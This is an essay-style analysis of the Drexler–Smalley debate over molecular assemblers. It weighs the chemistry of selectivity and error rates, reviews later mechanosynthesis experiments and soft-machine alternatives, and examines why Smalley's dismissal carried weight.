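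Smalley's premise is therefore wrong as he stated it, but this doesn't show that a dry assembler would work. The lipase came from a pig, whose cells built and folded it in water. None of these experiments involved a ribosome, and none of the enzymes made diamond or silicon. The results show that a protein can stay selective without water all around it, but they don't establish whether a designer could get similar selectivity from a rigid tool above a bare surface in a vacuum.

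Drexler could have corrected Smalley on this but did not. Kurzweil credits him with the correction and cites the magazine, but the correction does not appear in the printed letters. Bueno mentions non-water processes in a footnote as a reply Drexler might have made. He reasonably worries that if the assembler relied on chemical or biological processes, it might be hard to keep calling it mechanical.

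### Drexler's turn to factories

In his reply, which Kurzweil dates to 3 September, Drexler rejected the idea of a nanobot with a living cell inside it. He pointed instead to the factory design in *Nanosystems*, which uses computers for control and conveyors for transport. He thought Smalley's questions went "beyond chemistry to systems engineering", where problems such as errors and broken parts have familiar solutions, including spare components that take over when others fail.

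Smalley complained that Drexler had walked out of the room where they were discussing chemistry. Bueno agrees, and writes that Drexler addressed neither side of the dilemma. That is too harsh, because in between the conveyors Drexler made several chemical claims:

- Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, either in solution or by chemical vapour deposition, in which a gas reacts to leave a solid film on a surface.
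- A machine that keeps reactive molecules apart until they are supposed to meet will avoid most side reactions.
- Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can reproduce the effects of a solvent or a catalyst.
- Reactants held in the best orientation collide more than a trillion times a second, which speeds up the reaction.

Vapour deposition directly addresses Smalley's doubt about chemistry without water. Chip makers grow silicon that way, and Smalley's own buckyballs formed in a cooling carbon vapour. But the answer is only partial, because deposition coats a whole surface, while an assembler has to add material at one chosen spot without adding it to the next.

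The letter is weakest on chemical detail. Drexler did not work through a single reaction, although he had some to offer. Kurzweil lists calculations going back to 1991 on a tool that removes one hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. A picture caption in the magazine did give one specific reaction, the carbon deposition described earlier. For everything else, Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, whose analysis he said had survived ten years of scientific scrutiny. A few paragraphs later he called an independent scientific review "long-overdue", which raises some doubt about how close that scrutiny had been.

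Drexler also said little about how anyone would build the first factory. He planned to start with molecules that assemble themselves into machines working in solution, use those machines to gain limited positional control, and then use that control to build better machines. So he accepted wet tools for the early stages and dry ones for the later stages. Bensaude-Vincent explains that he wanted protein machines only for the first generation, because proteins are not tough enough for serious engineering. The wet tools would eventually have to make the first dry ones, and Drexler did not tell Smalley how they would do that.

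### Smalley's closing letter

Smalley's tone was angrier in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as desired, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He also repeated his claim that a simple mechanical motion could not guide the atoms through so many dimensions. Richard Jones answers this claim with his comparison to ordinary chemistry.

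That comparison does not address what Smalley wrote next. He agreed that a robot arm would produce some reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He quoted Drexler's advice to change the conditions or the target when that happened, and replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the remaining reactions would be more than "a very, very short list".

In this version, Smalley argued that few reactions would be reliable enough, which leaves open the possibility that some would be. He no longer argued that the machine's fingers could not fit or could not let go. He still concluded that an assembler "cannot be built", but that follows only if the reliable reactions are too few for the job.

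The two men's positions were also closer than either seems to have noticed. Smalley wanted a fairly large group of atoms around the reaction site, arranged to activate one molecule and bring in the other. Drexler had just proposed something similar, which was to fix helpful chemical groups beside the site. They differed because Smalley insisted that any such system needs a liquid, and he supported this only with the claim about enzymes and water.

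Instead of pursuing that, Smalley wrote that by failing to supply a working strategy, Drexler had "implicitly" agreed the idea could not work. Drexler had likewise taken Smalley's silence in July as agreement, but Smalley had less excuse, because Drexler had just written several paragraphs of disagreement.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 pupils in a school district near Houston. Hundreds had written essays beforehand, and he had read the best 30. He said nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised that there would be no such monster.

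The pupils' fear may well have been real, and it helps explain why Smalley cared so much, but it has no bearing on whether the machines would work. Drexler had already dropped the free-roaming nanobot, but his factories could still worry a reader who feared machines that copy themselves.

### How selective must a reaction be?

Smalley gave no numbers for his list, but a simple model shows what a reaction would need to get onto it. Suppose that two molecules can react in a right way and a wrong way, and that each way has an energy barrier to cross. If the barrier to the wrong reaction is higher by an amount ΔE, then

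wrong reactions / right reactions ≈ exp(−ΔE / kT)

where kT is the same thermal energy that makes the tip vibrate. The formula assumes equal prefactors, which means that the molecules attempt both reactions equally often. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). For comparison, breaking a typical single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV.

| Error rate | Gap needed at 300 K | Expected errors in a billion steps |
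|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.12 eV | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.36 eV | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.54 eV | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.71 eV | 0.001 |

A chemist is usually pleased when 99 per cent of a reaction's product is right, and can remove the rest. A machine that builds a solid object can't easily remove its mistakes afterwards, since they are locked inside. To reach an error rate of 10⁻¹², it needs an energy gap of about 0.7 eV, six times the gap that gives the chemist 99 per cent. Many reactions that work well in a laboratory would fail this test, which is why Smalley's revised objection deserves more respect than his fat-fingers objection.

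The right reaction also has to happen on time. Drexler spoke of a million steps a second, with more than a trillion collisions a second, so each step allows roughly a million attempts if the parts stay together for the full microsecond. If the reaction is to be late less than once in a trillion steps, its energy barrier must be below about 0.27 eV. The barrier to every wrong product must be much higher.

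None of this requires unusual physics. A gap of 0.7 eV is only a fifth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Cooling the machine to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, reduces the required gap to about 0.18 eV, although it also slows reactions that have energy barriers.

Positional control helps in a way that the formula does not show. If a tool never comes near the wrong site, the wrong reaction cannot happen there, however low its barrier is. Drexler made this point when he said that machines would prevent unwanted encounters. Chris, a commenter on *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, added that stiff surfaces remove further side reactions. A floppy molecule can reach a wrong arrangement by bending, but a rigid one usually has to break bonds first, which takes more energy.

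But positioning cannot keep apart two groups of atoms that are supposed to meet. If they can bond wrongly on contact, the designer depends on the energy gap. Drexler's remedy was to choose other conditions or make something else, and he claimed reliability only for "suitably chosen reactants". That is a sensible rule for an engineer, but with it Drexler conceded Smalley's point that some reactions will not work, and he left open how many will.

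The required length of the list depends on whether the machine has to be universal. A handful of reliable reactions might be enough for a factory that makes only diamond parts, but not for one that makes almost anything. The physicist Philip Moriarty took a similar position in an interview covered in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. He said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, but added that he had never been able to see why its supporters thought their schemes would extend to practically every element.

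Neither side could settle this by reasoning alone in 2003. Even a calculated energy gap is uncertain. The usual methods can easily be off by 0.1 eV, which changes the predicted error rate by a factor of nearly 50.

### Had Smalley read *Nanosystems*?

Some readers have concluded that Smalley never read *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book. *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a blog post from the month of the exchange, makes the complaint about critics in general. It says that everyone had read *Engines of Creation* but few people discussed *Nanosystems*, so critics guessed at Drexler's methods and guessed wrong.

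The case against Smalley rests on his questions about which liquid Drexler would use and whether Drexler really thought dry surfaces and a vacuum would be enough. *Nanosystems* is largely about machines that work on dry surfaces in a vacuum, so a reader of the book would have known the answer. Smalley also referred throughout to the "nanobot" of *Engines of Creation* and never cited a page or a calculation from *Nanosystems*, the later book.

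However, Smalley said in his closing letter that he had asked the questions to lead Drexler into discussing real chemistry, which would make them a debating device. He also wrote of "all of your writings" as though he knew them. And he had argued with Ralph Merkle about the subject in 1997, so he almost certainly knew that Drexler's allies had dry machines in mind.

Smalley probably had not read *Nanosystems* closely. He was trying to show that the chemistry was missing, so he would likely have addressed the book's chemistry if he had known it. This is an inference, and it matters more for the dilemma than for the short list. He would have learned from the book which reactions Drexler had in mind, but he could still have doubted that they would be enough for a general technology, as Moriarty did after long argument with Drexler's supporters.

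### Why they talked past each other

Bueno's explanation is incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for a dispute in which the two sides share no standard for judging who is right. He finds it in Drexler's and Smalley's theories, concepts and methods. Drexler was an engineer doing what he called theoretical applied science. He counted a device as possible if a careful analysis showed that it broke no known physical law, and his proposal met that standard. Smalley was a chemist and wanted effects that someone could produce and detect in a laboratory, a standard the proposal had hardly begun to meet.

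Bensaude-Vincent traces a similar split much further back, comparing Drexler's machines, built from rigid parts with one function each, to Descartes' picture of animals as clockwork. Chemists such as George Whitesides want components that assemble themselves, so they need no assembler. She describes Drexler's engineer as imposing a design on passive matter, and the chemist as more like a sailor who uses the wind. The contrast partly captures the tone of the letters. Drexler had once likened ordinary chemistry to shaking a box of car parts and hoping for a car, and Smalley evidently found Drexler's conveyor belts just as silly.

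Both divisions are less sharp than they sound. Drexler's route began with self-assembly, and Smalley had spent part of the 1990s calling for atomic precision on the dry side. They also shared more language than Bueno allows. Drexler appealed to transition-state theory, the standard account of how quickly reactions cross their energy barriers, and Smalley used a concept from the same theory when he spoke of guiding molecules along a "reaction coordinate". Two people who accept that theory can calculate the barriers for a given reaction and argue about the result.

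Bueno suggests a way out. Both men agreed that nobody could build or control anything at this scale without suitable instruments, such as scanning probe microscopes, and Bueno thinks this common ground favours Smalley's demand for detectable results. But it seems to support that demand only as a standard for saying that someone has *built* an assembler. As Drexler pointed out, engineers worked out a good deal about spaceflight before Sputnik. They didn't need a rocket that could reach orbit to show that orbit was possible. Bueno accepts that his suggestion doesn't prove Smalley's criticism right.

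Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered a different diagnosis in 2016. He argued that a useful dispute needs a thesis, a critique, a response and a counter-response. Critics who expect no reply can be careless, and so can defenders who expect no answer to their reply. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology as an example of a debate without a counter-response.

Zack Davis, who later took up the model, thinks that the exchange formally has all four steps but that the last doesn't answer the third. Drexler proposed assemblers, Smalley raised the fingers objection, and Drexler and his colleagues replied that ribosomes build with precision despite it. Smalley then answered that biology can't make the materials of modern technology. But Drexler and his colleagues had cited the ribosome only to show that fat and sticky fingers are not a fundamental barrier, and it shows that whether or not it can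 make steel.

Davis is right about the objection of 2001. Smalley never defended it against the ribosome, and although he granted that a tool of that kind could do precise chemistry, he didn't say how this affected his use of the word "fundamental". Davis's verdict seems to fit the objection about selectivity less well. Smalley said that dry chemistry would lack an enzyme's control, and Drexler replied that designers could choose reactions that work. Smalley quoted that reply and answered that very few such reactions would exist. This addressed Drexler's point, but neither man gave evidence. Drexler could have sent a fifth letter listing particular reactions with their calculated barriers, and Smalley could then have said which ones he disbelieved and why.

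## Has later work settled who was right?

Later work has settled part of the dispute. Since 2003, experimenters have repeatedly placed chosen atoms with a mechanical tip, and in 2026 a Canadian company reported an 18-atom carbon pattern made this way. Smalley's fat-fingers objection would have ruled that out. But nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, or a machine of Drexler's kind that copies itself, and the evidence on whether anyone could is still thin.

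The dispute ran together four claims:

- A machine can put a single atom or molecule in a chosen place by mechanical force.
- It can repeat this many times without making too many mistakes.
- Engineers can combine such machines into a factory that makes a wide range of products.
- The factory can make another factory.

Drexler needed all four, so Smalley needed only one to fail. But in 2001 he attacked the placing of single atoms, which turned out to be the easiest of the four to test.

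### Placing one atom

Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer had already spelled out "IBM" in 1990 with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. But xenon barely bonds to anything, so moving the atoms involved little chemistry, and Smalley was worried about atoms that form strong bonds.

Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan moved such atoms in 2003, the year of the published letters. They used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a sharp tip and a surface, on silicon cooled to about 80 kelvin. They pulled out a selected silicon atom by pressing the tip gently into the surface, and they also put a single atom into a hole they had made. They applied no voltage, so the atoms were moved by the force alone.

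In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues did something similar at room temperature, on silicon covered with a single layer of tin. When they brought the tip close enough, its last atom changed places with the surface atom below it. They wrote the letters "Si" with a dozen silicon atoms in about an hour and a half.

In both experiments one tip, itself made of atoms, released a strongly bonded atom where the operators wanted it, while the crystal held the neighbouring atoms in place. This refutes the claim that fat and sticky fingers make positional control impossible, but the technique was still far from a usable tool. Nobody had designed the last few atoms of the tips, and an experimenter who lost a good tip had to keep reshaping it until it happened to work again.

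### Tools with a known structure

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, found a way around the tip problem. They worked at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, and their co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who defended assemblers against Smalley in 2001.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp tip above a flat sample. The Ottawa group scattered upright tool molecules over the flat surface and mounted the workpiece above them, on the blunt end of a silicon probe. Chemists make the tool molecules in bulk, so they all have the same known structure. Each stands on three legs that support a rigid cage topped by a germanium atom. The germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms, which an iodine atom caps until the operators need them. The molecules also serve as imaging tips,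 so the operators can inspect the workpiece before and after a reaction.

The group first tried to remove single hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-coated silicon at 4.4 kelvin. They used a voltage to knock off the iodine cap, which left a very reactive carbon end. Then they set the voltage to zero, lined the tool up with one hydrogen atom, brought the two together and pulled them apart. If nothing had changed, they tried again 0.05 nanometres deeper. They calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (eV) blocks the transfer at larger distances but disappears as the tool gets closer. They removed the intended atom in 27 of 28 trials.

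Cowie and colleagues, from the same company, used the tool to add carbon. They knocked two hydrogen atoms off the silicon with voltage pulses, which left two reactive spots, and then pressed the carbon pair against them at zero voltage. The pair bridged the two spots in 184 of 197 trials. By repeating the procedure with fresh tool molecules, they placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also pressed a second pair onto one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported before.

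On bare silicon the same tool was much less reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials. In many of the others, the carbon stayed attached to the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. This is almost exactly the sticky-fingers problem Smalley described, but it happened only some of the time and the group could do something about it. They shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which strengthens its grip, then used the new molecule to remove silicon on purpose. This worked in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin.

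Calculated bond strengths alone would have misled a designer here. For the hydrogen-coated surface, Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.200 eV for the bond between the carbon pair and the tool, and 5.139 eV for the bond between the pair and the silicon. By those figures, the carbon should usually have stayed on the tool, but it went to the surface more than 90% of the time. The figures came from small stand-in molecules, and a fuller simulation of the approach and retraction did reproduce the transfer. Still, the 0.06 eV gap is smaller than the usual error of such methods, so chemists cannot yet compile a list of reliable reactions from a table of bond energies.

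Everyone who wrote these three papers works or used to work for the company, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private. That is a reason to want another laboratory to repeat the experiments. But the papers report failures as well as successes, and they describe the tools in enough detail for others to try the experiments.

### Repeating the step

The company's success rates so far are:

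| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom from coated silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Add a carbon pair to prepared, coated silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Add a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Lengthen the neighbouring pair to four atoms | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
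| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

Building two four-atom chains side by side takes four carbon transfers. Multiplying the four success rates gives about 70 per cent, which is respectable for eight atoms. But at 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps would all succeed only about once in a thousand attempts, and a machine of a billion atoms needs far more than a hundred steps. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues could aim for a particular structure for only about five steps before errors stopped them.

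The redesigned tool did not fail in 163 trials, but that doesn't show that it never fails. If a tool has no failures in *n* trials, its true failure rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 1.8 per cent. To demonstrate an error rate below one in a billion the same way, the group would need about three billion trials without a failure, which would take roughly 5,700 years at one a minute. So neither a supporter nor a sceptic with a single microscope can show whether the chemistry is good enough for a factory.

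Errors are less serious if the operators can correct them. In one case, Blue and colleagues saw that a loose silicon atom had stayed on the surface and removed it with another tool. They used the redesigned tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape. Inspecting the workpiece after every attempt makes correction possible, but it is slow, and Drexler's designs assumed about a million operations a second.

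The work is slow partly because people operate the equipment. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Automation could allow longer sequences and provide much better statistics, but it would not by itself change which bond breaks when the tool pulls away.

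The Ottawa group also uses each tool molecule only once, which is sensible in an experiment because the sample has plenty of them. A factory would have to reload its tools, which would add reactions, each with its own error rate.

### Moriarty and the diamond surface

Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who thought Smalley had misunderstood mechanosynthesis, became one of its most useful critics. His research involved moving molecules with scanning probes, and he asked about particular tools and surfaces.

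In correspondence with Drexler's ally Chris Phoenix in 2004, Moriarty examined a calculated reaction in which a tool would place two carbon atoms on diamond. He asked how an operator would find one tool with another to strip off a hydrogen atom, as the scheme required. In his own laboratory, he said, making a tip that could both image and position molecules took a great deal of patience, and even then the molecule often stuck to the tip permanently. Freitas, Merkle and their co-workers had found a related problem in their first simulations of the reaction, where the germanium version of the tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five. A later, larger simulation gave a better result.

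Moriarty's complaint was also about sticky fingers, but unlike Smalley, he said which tip, surface and step he doubted, so someone could check.

Moriarty (2005) set out his general position in *Nanotechnology: Radical New Science or Plus Ça Change?*, after a public debate in Nottingham. He called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules "demonstrably valid" as a concept, but said *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for each material, which he compared to a computer's low-level machine language. He wrote that even the simplest reaction in the book, mechanically removing one hydrogen atom, "remains to be implemented". He also thought the claim that assemblers could make virtually anything was "fundamentally flawed", because any workable set of reactions would suit only a narrow range of materials.

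Freitas and Merkle gave the fullest theoretical reply in 2008. They used calculations to design nine tools, made from carbon, germanium and hydrogen, that could build diamond, graphene and some simple carbon chains. They described 65 reaction sequences totalling 328 steps, and listed several hundred side reactions that might spoil the work. Their work was the sort of machine language Moriarty had asked for, at least on paper and for one family of materials. It also supplied some entries for Smalley's "very, very short list". It did not answer Moriarty's point about making virtually anything, and arguably supported it, since nine tools and three elements are a narrow range.

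Moriarty then tried to do the experiments. From 2008 he had a five-year British research grant of about £1.7 million, and he worked with Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poorly resolved images of its surface. On silicon, experimenters can often repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare.

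They gave up on diamond and turned to silicon, where they used a tip to reverse the tilt of pairs of surface atoms by force alone. This was a mechanical operation on single bonds, but it added nothing to the surface. The carbon tools that theorists had spent years optimising for diamond were therefore of little use to the collaboration's only experimental team.

The Ottawa results answer some of Moriarty's objections. The company mechanically removed single hydrogen atoms 20 years after he noted that nobody had done so, and its tool molecules solve much of the tip problem. In 2023 Moriarty pointed out that no one had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Adding carbon on top of carbon is a small step toward one. But the company did all this on silicon, so his judgement about diamond stands for now.

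### Would soft machines work better?

Richard Jones had defended the possibility of mechanosynthesis against Smalley's argument about dimensions, but he doubted that shrunken gears and conveyor belts were a good way to use it. He made his case in the book *Soft Machines* (2004).

Jones started from conditions inside a cell, where water molecules constantly bombard everything, small parts bend easily, and surfaces stick together. The liquid is so viscous at this scale that a moving part stops almost immediately once nothing pushes it. These conditions would hinder a shrunken gearbox, but cells make use of them. Random motion delivers their parts, stickiness helps the parts assemble, and proteins do much of their work by changing shape. Moriarty summarises the argument as saying that evolution has had a very long time to tune these principles, so an advanced nanotechnology is more likely to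 follow them than to copy large machines.

Drexler's supporters can reply that his factory would run in a vacuum, with no water to bombard it, and that evolution never had the chance to try stiff diamond parts. Engineers, after all, built airliners without using feathers. This is a fair answer to the argument about water, but Jones had separate doubts about dry machines. He asked whether the surfaces of tiny diamond parts would keep their designed shape, how much energy sliding parts would lose to friction, and how raw materials could enter the factory without letting contaminants in.

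The machines that chemists have built since 2003 give Jones some support, because the most capable ones work in liquids. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a short peptide. About 10¹⁸ copies worked at once and made milligrams of product. Each bond took hours to form, whereas a bacterial ribosome forms more than ten a second. The machine also copied a sequence that the chemists had to assemble on the thread beforehand by other means.

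In 2016 the same laboratory described a molecular arm that swings a cargo about two nanometres from one site to another when the chemists change the acidity. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the cargo molecules reached the second site without coming loose. The arm is much less reliable per step than the best Ottawa tools, but it doesn't need a vacuum, a microscope or liquid helium.

DNA gives designers more control over shape. In DNA origami, they fold a long strand into a chosen form with the help of many short ones. Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz used this method in 2016 to make a hinge that holds two molecules at a set distance. They could adjust the average distance in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom. But the distance fluctuated by about half a nanometre either way, or roughly three carbon–carbon bond lengths. A stiff, dry arm would wobble by only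 about 0.02 nanometres. A DNA hinge can bring two reactive groups together, but it fluctuates too much to single out one atom from its neighbours on a crystal.

Other groups have made DNA devices move. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues in Munich built a 25-nanometre arm that electric fields could swing between positions within milliseconds. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, reports on a review of the field in which chemists still name stability, large-scale production and manufacturing as obstacles.

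Jones seems to be right about which approach produces working machines sooner and in larger numbers, but that doesn't settle whether stiff, dry machines can work at all. The two approaches also currently do different jobs. Nobody has used a soft machine to put carbon on a chosen silicon atom, or run 10¹⁸ scanning probes at once.

### A factory, and a factory that copies itself

No one has built any part of the factory in *Nanosystems*. The Ottawa experiments correspond to a single workstation at its very start, and people still do the sorting, loading and inspection. Wang estimates in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that the company has shown 60 to 70 per cent of what an early set of tools requires. Wang was an early investor in the venture, and he concedes that the work is weaker on diamond surfaces and on a workstation that combines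 several tools. His estimate covers only the early tools, and nobody has a comparable list for conveyors, assembling larger parts or handling breakdowns.

Two artificial systems reproduce in a loose sense. The 2020 paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* describes soap-like molecules that gather into clusters, which speed up the production of more such molecules and later begin to make polymers. In 2017 Xiaojin He and colleagues at New York University copied a pattern in DNA origami. They doubled the number of copies with each cycle of heat and ultraviolet light, and had more than seven million after 24 cycles.

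Neither is close to a factory that makes factories. The soap-like clusters form without any positional control. The DNA system copied only a pattern, and people had to supply the finished origami pieces and run the heating cycles. The nine tools that Freitas and Merkle calculated are more relevant because the set was designed to build every tool in it from simple gases. That would remove one obstacle to copying if the reactions work as calculated. The tools would still need something to move, power and direct them, which the calculated set doesn't include.

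Living cells show that self-copying molecular systems are possible. It is still unknown whether a stiff, dry one is possible, and no experiment so far provides direct evidence either way.

### Why is there still no assembler?

Sceptics such as Moriarty and Jones say the chemistry explains why no one has built an assembler. Surfaces rearrange, tips fail, and each new material needs its own reactions. Supporters answer that hardly anyone has tried, whether or not Smalley's dismissal was a reason. Either explanation would account for the lack of an assembler today, so it is weaker evidence that Smalley was right than it first appears.

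A rough calculation shows that the absence of assemblers is weak evidence that they are impossible. Suppose someone in 2003 thought it equally likely that assemblers were possible and impossible. If they are possible but almost nobody works on them, the chance of having none by 2026 might be 95 per cent. Their absence then raises the probability that they are impossible only from 50 to about 51 per cent. If a large and competent programme had been running all along, with an even chance of succeeding by now if assemblers are possible, their absence would raise it to 67 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but the strength of the evidence clearly depends on how hard people tried to build assemblers.

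For most of the period, researchers made little effort to develop mechanosynthesis. Moriarty, who had no reason to favour its supporters, wrote in 2005 that an experimental programme to develop its basic form "does not exist", and that he would welcome one. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or range of reactions of such manufacturing systems, and recommended experiments to find out. Moriarty's own grant paid for one group, which spent less than a year on diamond.

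Lack of funding has become a weaker excuse since then. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government put $40 million into a $220 million project at CBN Nano Technologies. The company was to be the first to make atomically precise products on a commercial scale, starting with anti-fraud security features. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project was meant to last five years. Seven years after the announcement, the company has published patterns of up to 18 added atoms but has not announced a product.

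The first properly funded attempt achieved within a few years what nobody had managed before, but it has spent a great deal of money to manipulate very few atoms, so supporters and sceptics can both cite it. It is hard to tell how far the company has got, because it is private and Wang says he knows things about it that he cannot disclose. The funding argument seems to explain the lack of carbon experiments before about 2010 quite well. It explains less well why progress after 2019 has been slower than planned, although ambitious engineering projects often run late for reasons unrelated to the laws of physics.

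Investors will pay for programmable manufacturing when the parts are larger. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) describes a company that raised $250 million for a system that builds micro-machines directly from code. Its backers may have judged atomic precision too difficult or merely too far from a product, but we can't tell which from their investment.

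Some observations would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Error rates as tools improve.** If each redesign cuts errors by a large factor, the remaining problem is mostly effort. If several well-funded groups with different tools all get stuck at about one error in a hundred, chemistry is the better explanation.
- **Building upwards.** A group could stack many layers and check whether the unfinished structure keeps its shape. Frequent rearrangement, even with careful choices of material and building order, would favour the sceptics.
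- **Warmer conditions.** Reactions that work at 77 kelvin but fail at room temperature whatever the tool would leave Drexler with a cold and probably expensive factory, though not an impossible one.
- **New materials.** Success on diamond, or on several unrelated materials, would count against Moriarty's view that any set of reactions will have a narrow range.
- **Reloading.** A tool that takes on new carbon and places it thousands of times would remove a gap that no amount of single-use chemistry can fill.

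Blue and colleagues have found small pieces of evidence for both sides. Changing the tool took them from succeeding about half the time to succeeding 163 times in a row, which is what one would expect if the obstacle can be overcome with effort. But when they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the holes sometimes moved and formed unintended bonds, even at 4 kelvin.

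## Why did Smalley's dismissal carry weight?

In July 2003, Drexler told Smalley that his words had been "remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived". Drexler was complaining, but he was probably right. Smalley's 2001 article was two pages long and depended on an unsupported premise, yet journalists were still repeating the two problems it raised two years after Drexler and his colleagues had answered them.

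Smalley's audience was already inclined to agree with him. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced how American scientists, officials and enthusiasts talked about nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005. They found that in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the few scientists who had heard of the idea considered it science fiction. Smalley didn't have to persuade these scientists, but he gave them a reason they could quote.

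### A short argument and a long answer

Smalley's 1996 Nobel Prize helped his dismissal carry weight. Granqvist and Laurila describe it as a major source of legitimacy for him as a spokesman and for the new field as a whole. The prize was for work on buckyballs, which was relevant to the subject, but buckyballs form by themselves, so the work had given him no special experience of placing molecules with a tool. James Von Ehr, who founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex and sympathised with Drexler, said that Drexler had hurt his own cause by getting into a "pissing match" with a Nobel laureate. His remark was about Smalley's standing, and it would be true even if Drexler were right about the chemistry.

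Smalley's image was also easy to understand. Anyone can imagine fingers too thick and sticky for a delicate job, but following the reply means understanding strained double bonds and a tool that twists by a quarter turn. Even Drexler's mocking label, "Smalley fingers", kept attention on that image.

Smalley's conclusion was just as simple. He wrote that self-copying mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". A claim that they were probably many decades away and might never make more than a few materials would have been easier to defend, but it would have reassured fewer people. Drexler's answer included conditions such as "suitably chosen reactants", which a busy official would have found hard to use.

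Smalley published both of his pieces in magazines, which do not peer-review opinion articles. A reviewer would probably have asked why each atom needs its own arm and which published design had such arms. Drexler's replies were not peer-reviewed either. The one he wrote with co-authors appeared on the website of a small institute, where far fewer people would see it than read *Scientific American*.

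Smalley's last letter also gave readers a moral reason to take his side. He accused Drexler of having "scared our children" and asked "others in the chemical community" to help him reassure them, in a magazine that chemists read. Adam Keiper replied in The New Atlantis in 2004 that until someone showed Drexler's version of nanotechnology to be scientifically unsound, nobody could dismiss it just because it frightened children. Keiper was right, but Smalley's stated concern for children made it awkward to argue with him.

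Drexler used similar methods. In his first printed letter, he compared his studies to the calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project. In his second, he wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Neither comparison is evidence that assemblers are possible, though both give a reader reason to hope or fear that they are.

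Drexler also appealed to a Nobel laureate, Richard Feynman, whom he mentioned four times in his second letter. According to Granqvist and Laurila, Drexler's 1981 paper presented Feynman's largely forgotten talk as the origin of his idea, and the talk was too imprecise for anyone to use against him. Richard Jones, the physicist who favoured soft machines, later described the talk as a loosely linked set of ideas and thought that crediting Feynman understated Drexler's originality.

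### Deciding what counts as science

Boundary work is the effort to mark some people or ideas as outside real science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, described how it helps scientists gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they consider pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Boundary work can put the line in the right place, as when astronomers explain that astrology is not a science.

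Gary Stix, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, had already compared Drexler's writing to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells in a critical 1996 article (López, 2004, *Bridging the Gaps*). López argues that people in nanotechnology used the label "science fiction" to exclude work from the field, although their own forecasts relied on the same storytelling techniques as science fiction.

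Granqvist and Laurila's study shows how the boundary moved. They interviewed 16 people in 2006 and read 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper articles. They found two competing meanings of "nanotechnology", which changed over three periods:

| Period | Drexler's circle | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
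| 1986 to early 1990s | Self-copying molecular machines are coming, with vast benefits and dangers | The next step in making things smaller |
| Early 1990s to 1999 | Machinery for molecular manufacturing, as opposed to anything that happens to be tiny | A revolution in science and industry at very small scales |
| 2000 to 2005 | Long-term benefits, with less talk of self-copying | The same revolution, with risks discussed strictly within natural law |

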